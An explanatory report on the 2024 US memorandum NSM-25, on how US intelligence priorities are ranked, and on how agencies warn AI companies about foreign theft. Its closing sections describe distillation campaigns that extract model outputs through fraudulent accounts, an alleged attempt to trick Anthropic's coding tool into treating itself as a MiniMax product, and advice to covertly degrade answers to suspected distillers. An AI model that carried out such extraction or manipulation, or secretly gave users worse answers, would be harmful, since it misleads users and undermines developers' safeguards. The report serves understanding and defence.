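# The 2024 US memorandum that made foreign threats to American AI developers an intelligence priority

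## What the 2024 memorandum said about foreign threats to AI developers

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Joe Biden signed on October 24, 2024, was the first US national security memorandum devoted to artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should use AI. Section 3.2 concerns foreign states that try to take the technology from the American companies and universities that develop it. White House officials announced that Biden had made such operations a top-tier intelligence priority and had told agencies to give AI developers information about the threat. The published text is more modest than the announcement, and part of the memorandum is classified. President Donald Trump rescinded and replaced NSM-25 on June 5, 2026.

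A national security memorandum is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, is addressed to cabinet secretaries and the heads of agencies such as the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA). It is not addressed to any company and does not require companies to do anything. Under section 8, it creates no enforceable rights, so a company could not sue the government for failing to act. The section also makes the whole programme subject to the money Congress appropriates. On a briefing call the day before the release, a reporter asked about making AI companies' voluntary safety commitments binding. According to the White House's published transcript, an official answered that the emphasis was on commitments the government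 itself was making.

Biden had asked for the memorandum a year earlier, in section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110, his general order on AI. Officials on the call said that worry about "strategic surprise" had prompted it, because private firms had driven the recent advances and a rival such as China might gain an advantage if the national security agencies were slow to adopt them. When Jake Sullivan, Biden's National Security Advisor, presented NSM-25 at the National Defense University, he said that many of the technological leaps of the previous 80 years had come out of public research, funding and procurement, but that most of the recent progress in AI had not. This complicates counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies, because the secrets are on corporate networks that the government neither owns nor guards. Emelia Probasco said in a set of expert reactions from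 CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, that the companies understand AI but know less than the government about foreign threats.

### The threat as officials saw it

Section 3.2(a) of the memorandum begins with the judgement that foreign states "almost certainly" aim to obtain American AI advances and repurpose them for their own national security goals. *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the memorandum never names China, which the paper considers by far the most formidable competitor.

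The paragraph then lists techniques that competitors have used to collect American scientific knowledge: research collaborations, investment schemes, insider threats and advanced cyber espionage. A collaboration can give a foreign partner legitimate access to a laboratory's work, and an investment can give an investor similar access. An insider threat is an employee or contractor who takes material out. Cyber espionage involves breaking into computer systems from outside, which non-state groups can also do. CSIS cited a 2022 breach in which criminals took information about chip designs from Nvidia, along with the usernames and passwords of more than 71,000 employees.

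The published memorandum describes no specific incident. One well-documented case from the same year involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. According to the indictment, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* summarised in March 2024, Ding began copying confidential files in May 2022 and within a year had uploaded more than 500 of them to a personal Google Cloud account. He allegedly copied data from Google's source files into the Notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those, which got past the software Google used to catch data leaving its network. Meanwhile, a young Chinese company had offered to make him chief technology officer, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company. Prosecutors alleged that in December 2023 he let a colleague scan his badge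 at a Google building so that he would seem to be at work in the United States while he was in China.

On January 29, 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the stolen material described Google's custom AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a specialised network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors also had to show that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. They pointed to his application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and argued he meant to help two entities that the Chinese government controls.

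In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts against former Google engineer Ding but let the trade-secret counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria found that the evidence did not prove deliberate collusion with the Chinese government and called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On September 1, Ding was sentenced to one year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), with five entities sanctioned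 in total (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

The case is good evidence that one trusted employee could steal a leading company's designs with ordinary office software. It is weaker evidence of the "foreign intelligence threats" named in the title of section 3.2, because the only verdicts that tied the theft to a foreign government did not stand. An agency that watches foreign intelligence services could easily miss an employee who is stealing for his own startup.

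### Section 3.2, clause by clause

Section 3.2 alternates statements of policy with orders. The statements set a direction, while the orders name an agency and use the word "shall".

Section 3.2(a) makes it policy to protect the AI intellectual property of industry, civil society and universities, and related infrastructure, from foreign intelligence threats, and to provide, "as necessary", "appropriate Government assistance to relevant non-government entities". This is the closest section 3.2 comes to promising AI companies help, but the qualifiers leave the decision to the agencies. None of the orders that follow provides for this assistance, so the published text does not specify which agency should help a company, what help it should give, or by when.

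In section 3.2(b)(i), Biden gave the staff of the National Security Council (NSC) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 US intelligence organisations, 90 days to review two documents and make recommendations. The President's Intelligence Priorities lists the topics on which the president most needs intelligence, and the National Intelligence Priorities Framework is a classified system that turns that list into ranked topics for the agencies. The recommendations were to ensure that the priorities "improve identification and assessment" of foreign intelligence threats to the American AI sector and to closely related industries such as chip design and production. The clause does not raise the rank of any topic or require anyone to adopt the recommendations. The 90 days ended on January 22, 2025, two days after Biden left office.

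Section 3.2(b)(ii) gave ODNI 180 days to work with the departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security to identify "critical nodes" in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. NSM-25 does not define a node, but a chip factory, or the maker of a part that few others can produce, would be a natural candidate. The clause requires the agencies to go beyond recommendations and take "all steps, as appropriate and consistent with applicable law" to reduce the risks on an ongoing basis. Helping a company fix a weakness could count as such a step, but the clause does not require the agencies to show the list to the companies on it.

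Section 3.2(c) covers "gray-zone methods". *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government’s Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) explains these as tactics that do not trigger a clear legal response. Biden's examples are technology transfer and data localization requirements. A government might make a foreign company share its technology with a local partner, or keep its data on local servers, as a condition of entering the market.

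This paragraph of the memorandum directs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the interagency body that screens foreign investments for national security risks. CFIUS "shall, as appropriate, consider" whether a deal gives a foreign actor access to proprietary information on training techniques, algorithmic improvements, hardware advances or "critical technical artifacts". In effect, Biden added a question to reviews that CFIUS already conducts. The clause does not require CFIUS to block any deal, and screening investments in the United States probably does little about conditions that a foreign government sets in its own market.

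Section 7 defines "critical technical artifacts" as information, usually specific to one model or a group of related models, that would make the model's capabilities substantially cheaper for someone other than the developer to recreate, attain or use. The main example is model weights, which are the final values of the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training, using enormous amounts of computation, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without training it. Section 7 also includes training data and code in some cases, and notes that other kinds of information may matter more under future technical approaches.

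Most of what Ding took probably falls outside this definition, because plans for chips and data centres are not specific to a single model. They would still interest CFIUS as hardware advances if a foreign investor sought access to them through a deal.

### What officials announced

The administration described these provisions in stronger terms on the day of the signing, in the official fact sheet on NSM-25, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), and in Sullivan's speech that morning. Their wording differs from the memorandum's on each point that matters to an AI company.

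| | Intelligence priority | Information for AI developers | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum, section 3.2 | NSC staff and ODNI review the priorities within 90 days and "make recommendations" | "Appropriate Government assistance", as necessary; no agency or deadline | No provision |
| White House fact sheet | NSM-25 "makes" collection on competitors' operations against the AI sector a top-tier priority | NSM-25 "directs" agencies to provide timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information | No mention |
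| Sullivan's speech | NSM-25 "establishes" addressing adversary threats to the AI sector as a top-tier priority | NSM-25 "directs" people across government to work more closely with developers and provide such information | "More resources and more personnel" |

The two announcements also differ. "Collection" in the fact sheet means gathering intelligence about what foreign services are doing. Sullivan spoke of "addressing" the threats and of people and money for "combating" them, which sounds like a wider task. Neither Sullivan nor the fact sheet explained what puts a priority in the top tier, which depends on how the government ranks its intelligence topics. Sullivan acknowledged in the same speech that the administration still wanted to work with Congress to get the memorandum's requirements funded.

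The published order closest to the promise about informing developers is in section 3.3(h)(ii) rather than section 3.2. It requires the Defense Department, the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, where appropriate, to publish unclassified guidance on known AI vulnerabilities and threats and on how to deal with them. Such guidance is useful, but it doesn't give a company timely warning that a foreign service is inside its network. Section 3.3(e)(iv) provides for the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to contact individual developers, but about findings that their own models could seriously harm public safety, not about foreign spying.

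Early readers differed on how much NSM-25 had already done. Parrish and colleagues kept close to the text and described an order to issue recommendations. Jacob Feldgoise, writing for CSET, was similarly careful, saying that NSM-25 "aims to ensure" that the intelligence priorities cover threats to the chip industry. His colleague Igor Mikolic-Torreira wrote that it directs agencies to help the AI industry protect itself from foreign espionage, which is closer to the fact sheet. The analysts at CSIS went furthest, writing that the memorandum extends US counterintelligence activities to the key players in the AI industry, and cited Sullivan for the extra resources. They justified the extension by arguing that it makes little sense to spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on frontier models if China can steal them cheaply.

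One plausible explanation for the gap is that the stronger orders are in the classified annex. An official on the briefing call said that the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats". It evidently contains instructions as well as analysis, because section 6 requires ODNI and six other bodies to report on what they have done about their "taskings" in it. The public description of the annex in section 1 mentions countering adversaries' use of AI but not their theft of it. That description is not exhaustive, however, so the annex may also cover theft.

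Alternatively, officials may have described an expected result as if it had already happened. Sullivan's NSC staff were to carry out the review with ODNI, and he probably had a fair idea of what they would recommend. If the annex had already settled the ranking, a 90-day review of the same priorities would have been less necessary. The fact sheet is also imprecise elsewhere. It describes the AI Safety Institute as industry's "primary port of contact" in the government, but the memorandum's text gives the institute that role only for voluntary model testing. However, this explanation fits the claim about the priority better than the claim about giving developers information, because no pending review in the published text would have led to an order to share it.

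The public record does not show which of the two is right. They could both be right if the annex ordered agencies to inform developers while the ranking waited for the review.

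## How an intelligence priority is set and what it changes

Under Intelligence Community Directive 204, ODNI's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, the president and the National Security Advisor choose the top-tier intelligence priorities. Jake Sullivan, who announced that threats to the AI sector were a top-tier priority, was therefore one of the two people who could make them one. He and Biden did not have to wait for the 90-day review in section 3.2 of NSM-25 or publish their decision. They could have changed the ranking before the memorandum came out, but the rules do not show that they did.

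Directive 204 covers the agencies' role in setting intelligence priorities. John Ratcliffe, then Trump's Director of National Intelligence, signed it on January 7, 2021. The president's role is described in *National Security Memorandum/NSM-12*, which Biden signed on July 12, 2022.

### From the president's list to a ranked matrix

The President's Intelligence Priorities start with the Deputies Committee, made up of the deputies of the National Security Council's members. NSC staff prepare the discussion in a smaller, restricted committee. The deputies must update the list at least every two years and recommend it to the president for approval. If they cannot agree, the question goes to the Principals Committee, made up of the cabinet members themselves, and if the principals cannot agree, the president decides. Counting from the signing of NSM-12, the first update was due by July 2024. If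 the deputies kept to that schedule, the review Biden ordered in October 2024 was an extra one between regular updates.

ODNI then turns the list into the National Intelligence Priorities Framework (NIPF). The best public description of its layout is *NIPF* (2003), an internal NSA staff notice leaked by Edward Snowden. It describes a matrix that links intelligence issues to particular places or organisations. Missile development might rank higher for North Korea than for a friendlier country. By the same logic, "threats to the AI sector" would have a separate rank for each country or group that the agencies watch, and officials have not said which of these they put in the top tier. Much may have changed since 2003, but Directive 204 still refers to a "priorities matrix".

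Each topic has an expert, a senior official who leads the discussion of how to rank it. Cabinet departments and intelligence agencies submit requests, and the expert settles conflicts between them and recommends a ranking to the Director of National Intelligence. Only the director may change a ranking, whether on instructions from the president or the National Security Advisor, after a routine review, or at any time to deal with an emerging issue. Under Directive 204, officials must weigh the risk that a priority becomes known, presumably because a foreign service that learns what American agencies are looking for can change its methods. The Biden administration accepted some of that risk when it announced that foreign threats to American AI developers were a priority.

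NSM-12 also gives the director a faster way to respond to an emerging threat or a crisis. After consulting the National Security Advisor, the director can raise any item in the NIPF to "Priority 1". Each increase lasts at most 180 days, but NSM-12 doesn't limit the number of consecutive increases. Neither document explains whether Priority 1 is the same as the "top tier", though the two are probably similar.

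The route determines how long a ranking lasts. A temporary increase that began on the day of Sullivan's speech would have expired on April 22, 2025 unless the director renewed it. A topic the president approved for the top tier would have stayed there until somebody changed the list. Officials never disclosed which route they used, if they used either.

### What a high rank does

The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* calls the NIPF "perhaps the single most important administrative tool" for managing US intelligence. It works largely through common codes, which agencies put on their collection requirements (formal requests for information that collectors try to fill) and on their plans for analysis. Managers can use the codes to see which priority a request serves when two requests compete for the same satellite or linguist. A board of officials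 from across the agencies also uses the priorities to recommend better uses of collection resources.

The codes also let ODNI track how much each agency produces on each priority, using the agency reports it keeps in a central repository, the Library of National Intelligence. The director reports to the president every year on how well the agencies have responded to the priorities. An agency that has produced nothing on a top-tier topic will probably have to explain why.

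The rank affects spending less directly. Under both documents the priorities "inform" budgets, and under NSM-12 they also inform personnel decisions. An agency head has to take them into account but can still decide that something else needs the money more. Congress decides the total, and the director manages the funds that Congress has authorised and appropriated, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024) explains. A new rank can therefore redirect existing staff fairly quickly, but new posts have to wait for a budget. No ranking could deliver new money by itself, which is a reason for caution about Sullivan's promise of "more resources and more personnel".

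A high rank does not give any agency new legal power. The clearest example is signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals. Under Biden's *Executive Order 14086* (2022), an agency first needs authority from a statute or presidential directive to collect it. The agency must then determine that the collection is necessary to advance a "validated intelligence priority".

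Validation happens before the director presents the NIPF to the president. ODNI's civil liberties officer assesses whether each priority serves at least one of twelve permitted objectives, avoids a set of prohibited ones, and was set with proper regard for people's privacy. The director may disagree, but must then send the president both the officer's assessment and his or her own view. In narrow circumstances, such as when a need arises too suddenly for this process, the president or the head of an agency can set a priority directly under the same criteria.

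Collecting intelligence on espionage against AI developers should easily pass this test, since the permitted objectives include protection against foreign spying and cyberattacks. The order is stricter about helping American companies compete, and lets the NSA collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its allies. The NSA could try to learn whether a foreign service was targeting an American lab, but it could not steal a foreign lab's training methods to give the American lab a commercial advantage.

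These rules apply to priorities of every rank, so moving a topic up does not create new powers to intercept communications. A higher rank may affect a close decision, because collection has to be proportionate to the importance of the priority it serves. An official could reasonably accept more intrusion for a top-tier topic than for a minor one, but must still consider less intrusive sources first, such as diplomatic reporting and public information.

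An intelligence priority's rank does not require anyone to share information with companies. NSM-12 and Directive 204 do not mention companies. Directive 204 provides for a version of the matrix that ODNI can show to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but the other intended readers are government departments. Executive Order 14086 leaves agencies free to share information about cyber threats and to warn potential victims of crime, but does not require them to. Other rules set the duties and channels for such warnings.

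### A hypothetical recruitment

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants the training code of an American frontier lab, a company that develops some of the most capable AI models. One of its officers poses as a headhunter and offers an engineer at the lab a well-paid consulting job abroad. The ranks and numbers in this example are hypothetical because the real National Intelligence Priorities Framework (NIPF) is classified.

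At first, espionage against AI companies ranks low among the priorities for this country. A CIA officer can meet his source inside the foreign service for only an hour every few weeks, and questions about missiles and war plans come first and use up the hour. The NSA has intercepted some of the headhunter's messages among thousands of others, but no linguist has opened them. A year earlier, the same headhunter wrote to an engineer at a chip company. An analyst who compared the two approaches might see a pattern, but no analyst works on the topic.

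The director then moves the topic to the top tier. At the next meeting, the CIA officer asks early which American AI companies the service is interested in, and the source remembers hearing the name of the lab. NSA linguists look for messages about it and find the headhunter's. They needed no new authority to do this, because the priority was already valid at its old rank. A newly assigned analyst connects the headhunter to the chip company. The FBI, which leads counterintelligence inside the United States, now has something to investigate that it would otherwise have lacked, but it still needs court approval to tap anyone's phone. At the end of the year, ODNI can count the reports that carry the topic's code.

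The engineer and the lab may still know nothing about this. The agencies now hold information that could protect them, but the change in priority does not require the agencies to share it.

The higher rank could also make no difference. The source might never have heard of the operation, or the headhunter might use a channel that no American agency can read. Agencies ask a higher-ranked question sooner and more often, but they still won't get an answer without good access to the foreign intelligence service.

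The extra time for a new priority has to be taken from other topics. Suppose the NSA's linguists for this country can get through 400 hours of recordings a week. They spend 200 hours on missiles, 120 on the intentions of the country's leaders, 70 on sanctions evasion and 10 on AI espionage. After the change, managers want 100 hours for AI espionage, and they keep missiles at 200 because that topic is also in the top tier. The other two topics must therefore lose 90 hours between them. Leadership might fall to 80 hours and sanctions evasion to 20, and a smuggling network that the linguists would have found in the missing 50 hours may go unnoticed. Such losses are hard to see from outside the agency, and often from inside it, because nobody can report what was in recordings that nobody heard.

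The agencies went through a much larger shift of this kind after the attacks of September 11, 2001. John Sipher, who spent nearly three decades at the CIA working on Russia, recalled in Michigan Public's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026) that hunting terrorists "was not something that we trained for" and that the agencies had to learn new methods and develop new technology. Officers who know how to recruit diplomats would probably also need time to learn what an AI lab has that is worth stealing. In the example, the 90 transferred hours would be less useful in the first months than they were on the old topics.

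Each topic added to the top tier also slightly reduces the advantage of being there, and topics competing for a higher rank can need the same specialists. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and security think tank, argued in its *Memorandum for President Trump on the Intelligence Community* that collection on foreign technology and economics, particularly China's, should rise in both the president's list and the NIPF, with some issues in the first or second tier. That proposal concerns what China is building, while NSM-25 was about what foreign services are taking from American companies. Both need people who understand AI and, often, the same foreign language.

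### The deadlines, and whether the rules still apply

The 90-day review was due on January 22, 2025, two days into Trump's term, and ODNI's supply-chain list was due on April 22. The day after the signing, McKenzie (2024) pointed out in *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security* that most of NSM-25's deadlines came after the change of president. The new administration therefore had a great deal of discretion over them.

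There is no public sign that NSC staff and ODNI completed the review, but this is only weak evidence that they abandoned it. Biden's staff had 88 of the 90 days, enough to finish or nearly finish, and recommendations about a classified ranking would normally stay classified. Even if they did finish, Trump and his advisers could accept or ignore the result after January 20. It is also unclear whether ODNI delivered the supply-chain list. NSM-25 did not require ODNI to publish it, and ODNI would be unlikely to volunteer a list of the AI industry's weakest points.

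Trump ended both orders with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance." It does not name NSM-12, which can hardly count as guidance associated with NSM-25 because it is two years older and applies to every intelligence topic. If Biden had already changed the ranking, rescinding NSM-25 would not necessarily have changed it back, because the rank is recorded in the priorities themselves.

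NSM-12 appears to be still in force. Directives from earlier administrations remain in effect until a president rescinds or supersedes them, as the Federation of American Scientists notes in its list of Biden's memoranda. Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda on his first day back in office and had his advisers draw up lists of more, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). No published rescission of NSM-12 has been found, though an unpublished one is possible. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) has a similar number but is about the cybersecurity of national security systems and replaces NSM-8. Trump also reorganised the National Security Council in January 2025, but this need not disrupt the process, because NSM-12 refers to the Deputies Committee under Biden's arrangements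 "or a successor directive".

Directive 204 also seems to still be in force. A July 2026 copy of ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* includes it, and ODNI's *IC Policies & Directives* describes the published list as one of active policies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* marks two other directives, on diversity and gender identity, as withdrawn in January 2025, and shows no newer version of 204. The text is somewhat out of date because it cites as an authority a directive that President George W. Bush signed in 2003 and Biden revoked in NSM-12, though it also rests on the National Security Act. It could change soon, since a notice in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Memorandums* describes the agencies' policies as under review.

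The office that runs this system has shrunk considerably. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Tulsi Gabbard, the first Director of National Intelligence of Trump's second term, boasted of cutting its staff by 40 percent, and that her acting successor, Bill Pulte, began further cuts in June 2026. The departures included senior officers who oversaw analysis on Russia, China and Europe, according to a July report in the same newspaper. Directive 204 assigns day-to-day management of the NIPF to the deputy director for mission integration, and by mid-2026 ODNI listed only an acting official in that post.

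## How agencies warn and assist AI companies

In the example of the false headhunter, the lab learns of the approach only if an agency decides to tell it. When officials announced NSM-25, they promised AI developers timely information of this kind, but the published text set up no channel for delivering it. Agencies therefore rely on channels they built for other purposes, mostly to deal with cyberattacks.

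### From an intercepted message to a security team

Suppose an NSA linguist opens a message in which the headhunter tells his superior that an engineer at the lab is interested. The linguist's report to other agencies is highly classified, because it would reveal that the NSA can read the headhunter's messages. The linguist also normally replaces the lab's name with a phrase such as "a US company", since the privacy rules for intercepted communications protect American companies as well as individuals. An FBI agent who wants to warn the lab must first ask the NSA which company it is.

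Someone then has to write a version that the lab can receive. Intelligence officers call this a tearline, because the less secret summary in a printed report sat below a line where a reader could tear the page. The writer keeps the substance of the report and removes whatever would expose sources and methods. Directive 209, listed in ODNI's *ICD 101* as "Tearline Production and Dissemination," governs the practice. A tearline can still be classified, though at a lower level than the full report, so a company without cleared staff may need another version.

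Removing details from a warning makes it safer to release but less useful. If the lab had the headhunter's false name, it could search its email for him in minutes. If it knows only that a foreign service is offering consulting work to AI engineers, it can do little more than remind its staff to report unusual job offers. But an engineer who has the name might confront the headhunter, and the foreign service might then realise that someone is reading its messages. An agency with a rare source therefore has a strong reason to send a vaguer warning or none at all.

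The agencies can deliver a warning by sending an FBI agent to the lab, having an official brief a cleared employee in a secure room, or publishing a joint bulletin for the whole industry. If the warning is about a headhunter, for example, the lab's security team then looks for employees who have had contact with that person and checks which files those employees opened. If the lab reports what it finds, the FBI may be able to identify other targets.

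### Who makes the call

The FBI is the obvious agency to give the warning in this case because it leads domestic counterintelligence, has offices near the labs, and can investigate the person it is warning about.

The NSA can offer companies more help against foreign hacking. Its AI Security Center, announced in 2023, is part of the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies, according to Blaze Media's *NSA to launch AI Security Center to oversee development and integration*. Much of the AI Security Center's visible work is general guidance, such as the May 2025 advice on AI data security in NSA's *News & Highlights*.

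Congress has since required the NSA's director to write more guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, and to keep it updated. The requirement is in Section 6601 of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), in force since December 18, 2025. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")*, the section applies mainly to the government, and the NSA can issue the guidance in classified or unclassified form. A related bill, described in SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*, would have the AI Security Center cover stolen model weights, insider threats and cyberespionage.

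The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the civilian agency that helps companies defend their networks. It runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership with industry. DefendEdge's *CISA Releases the JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook and Fact Sheet* describes the partnership's procedure for AI, in which partners voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities. The playbook explains how that information is protected and what CISA will do with it.

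These roles overlap. A hacked lab could reasonably call any of the three agencies, and a foreign intelligence service that recruits an employee may also want that employee's password. NSM-25's published text does not settle which agency should lead.

### The duty to warn covers violence, not theft

Intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn under Directive 191 of 2015. Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015) quotes the directive, which applies to credible and specific information about an impending threat of "intentional killing, serious bodily injury, or kidnapping". It covers threats to a place of business only if they are of this kind. An agency that learned of a plan to bomb an occupied data centre would normally have to warn the people there or those responsible for protecting them, but the duty would not apply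 to a plan to copy model weights from the same building.

Soon after the directive appeared, emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* asked whether it might also cover cyberattacks, since it treats corporations as persons. The quoted wording gives little support for that reading, unless a cyberattack could injure someone. The FBI's notification rule, listed in Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"*, also concerns threats of death or serious injury.

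ODNI's *ICD 190*, a directive on "critical information", covers malicious cyber activity with significant consequences. However, it is meant for alerting the president and other senior officials quickly, not for warning the victim.

The nearest equivalent for theft is Executive Order 13636, which President Barack Obama signed in 2013. He told agencies to produce unclassified reports on cyber threats to specific targets and to set up a process for delivering them to those targets quickly. These reports would help a lab whose network a foreign service had entered, but they probably would not help with the headhunter, who hasn't touched a computer system.

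### Where the path breaks

Classification causes problems even when a report has a tearline. A company needs a government agency to sponsor its staff for security clearances, and the checks can take months. AI labs employ many foreign citizens, who are generally not eligible. The labs do not publish how many cleared employees they have. Even at a lab with several, a cleared employee may be unable to tell the engineer who runs an affected system why it needs changing.

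Delay matters more for some threats than for others. A warning about a slow recruitment may still be useful after a month, but a document that three agencies have to approve can't keep up with a threat that changes within a day. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reportedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

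Agencies also need information from the companies, which may hold it back because their records contain customers' data, a disclosed breach can bring lawsuits, and rivals that exchange information may worry about competition law. To ease these fears, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack under its rules, and gives them an antitrust exemption for sharing with one another. It also requires agencies to develop procedures for giving classified threat information to people outside government who hold security clearances.

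However, the act lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November and later extended it to September 30, 2026. Information that companies shared before an expiry keeps its protection, but anything they share afterwards is not protected. A company that wants to rely on the act now needs to check whether Congress has extended it beyond September 30, 2026.

It is also unclear how fully the act covers threats to AI labs, because its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. The act would clearly cover a lab's report of stolen passwords, but it might not cover a report that a customer used a paid account to train a rival model. That could change if the customer used a false identity or had a commercial contract.

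### Buying answers and stealing weights

That customer is using distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work, as DeepSeek did with Anthropic's Claude, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

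Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model, including any abilities its developer has not released, and never needs to contact the developer again. Distilling a model provides only its answers to the questions asked, and the distiller still needs a capable model to train on them and the chips to do it. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times.

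The developer is also much better placed than an intelligence agency to notice distillation, because distillation takes thousands or millions of requests to the developer's own servers, and the developer has logs of them. Copying weights may take a single intrusion that leaves few traces, and a foreign intelligence source might reveal it before the company notices.

The law also treats the two differently. Copying secret weights is a fairly plain case of trade-secret theft. Someone who buys a model's answers and trains on them has broken the seller's terms, but Just Security calls it a "novel question" whether the answers are trade secrets. It says computer-access law may fit better if the buyer used false credentials. In Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), a Chinese compliance specialist said American companies had lobbied instead of suing because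 neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

### From the companies' disclosures to the advisory

The companies warned of the problem before the agencies did. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on competition with China that DeepSeek's employees had written code to get around OpenAI's access restrictions and collect its models' outputs. On February 23, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, a figure that eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) repeats. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models.

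Kratsios responded on April 23 with NSTM-4, a memorandum to the heads of federal agencies. He said that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale" campaigns, based mainly in China, and planned to share intelligence on them, including their tactics, with American AI companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The administration would also help companies coordinate their defences and work with them to develop best practices, as Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reported. This was a clearer public promise to inform AI companies than anything in section 3.2 of NSM-25, although it concerned only distillation. OpenAI had suggested intelligence sharing as one useful measure.

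Over the following months, Trump signed NSPM-11, which lists forms of help for AI companies, and Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 more fraudulent accounts. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of taking capabilities from Anthropic's Claude Fable model. On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the most detailed public warning so far, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies marked it for sharing without restriction, so labs don't need a clearance to read it.

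The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Tokens are the fragments of text that models process. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model on data from Claude Fable 5, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. They say distillation is the core of the six companies' development strategy and happened "likely with Chinese government awareness".

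The advice to American developers is to look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. They should also compare findings with other model providers, cloud companies and resellers, since one campaign can be spread across all of them. Finally, they should subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training.

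The last recommendation is the most contentious. The agencies advise against telling suspected distillers about the change, since the distillers could then work around it, but want developers to inform legitimate safety researchers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objected that any ordinary customer mistaken for a distiller would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Such mistakes seem likely because a large business can generate much of the same traffic as a distiller. A developer could reduce the harm by investigating heavy users before altering their answers, though this gives a real distiller more time.

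### What the agencies added

American AI companies had already made much of the advisory's information public. Anthropic had named four of the six companies in its accusations of February and June, and its count of 16 million exchanges is more precise than the agencies' "millions". A lab that had followed the February disclosures already knew the general method.

The agencies did add information from across companies. Anthropic can see requests to Claude but not to Gemini, while the advisory lists which models from several American developers each Chinese company allegedly used. It also adds StepFun and Z.AI to the Chinese companies named, and links particular data to the Chinese models allegedly trained on it. A developer cannot directly see what a customer trains with its models' answers, so that link may rest on intelligence from inside the Chinese companies, similarities between the models,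 or guesswork.

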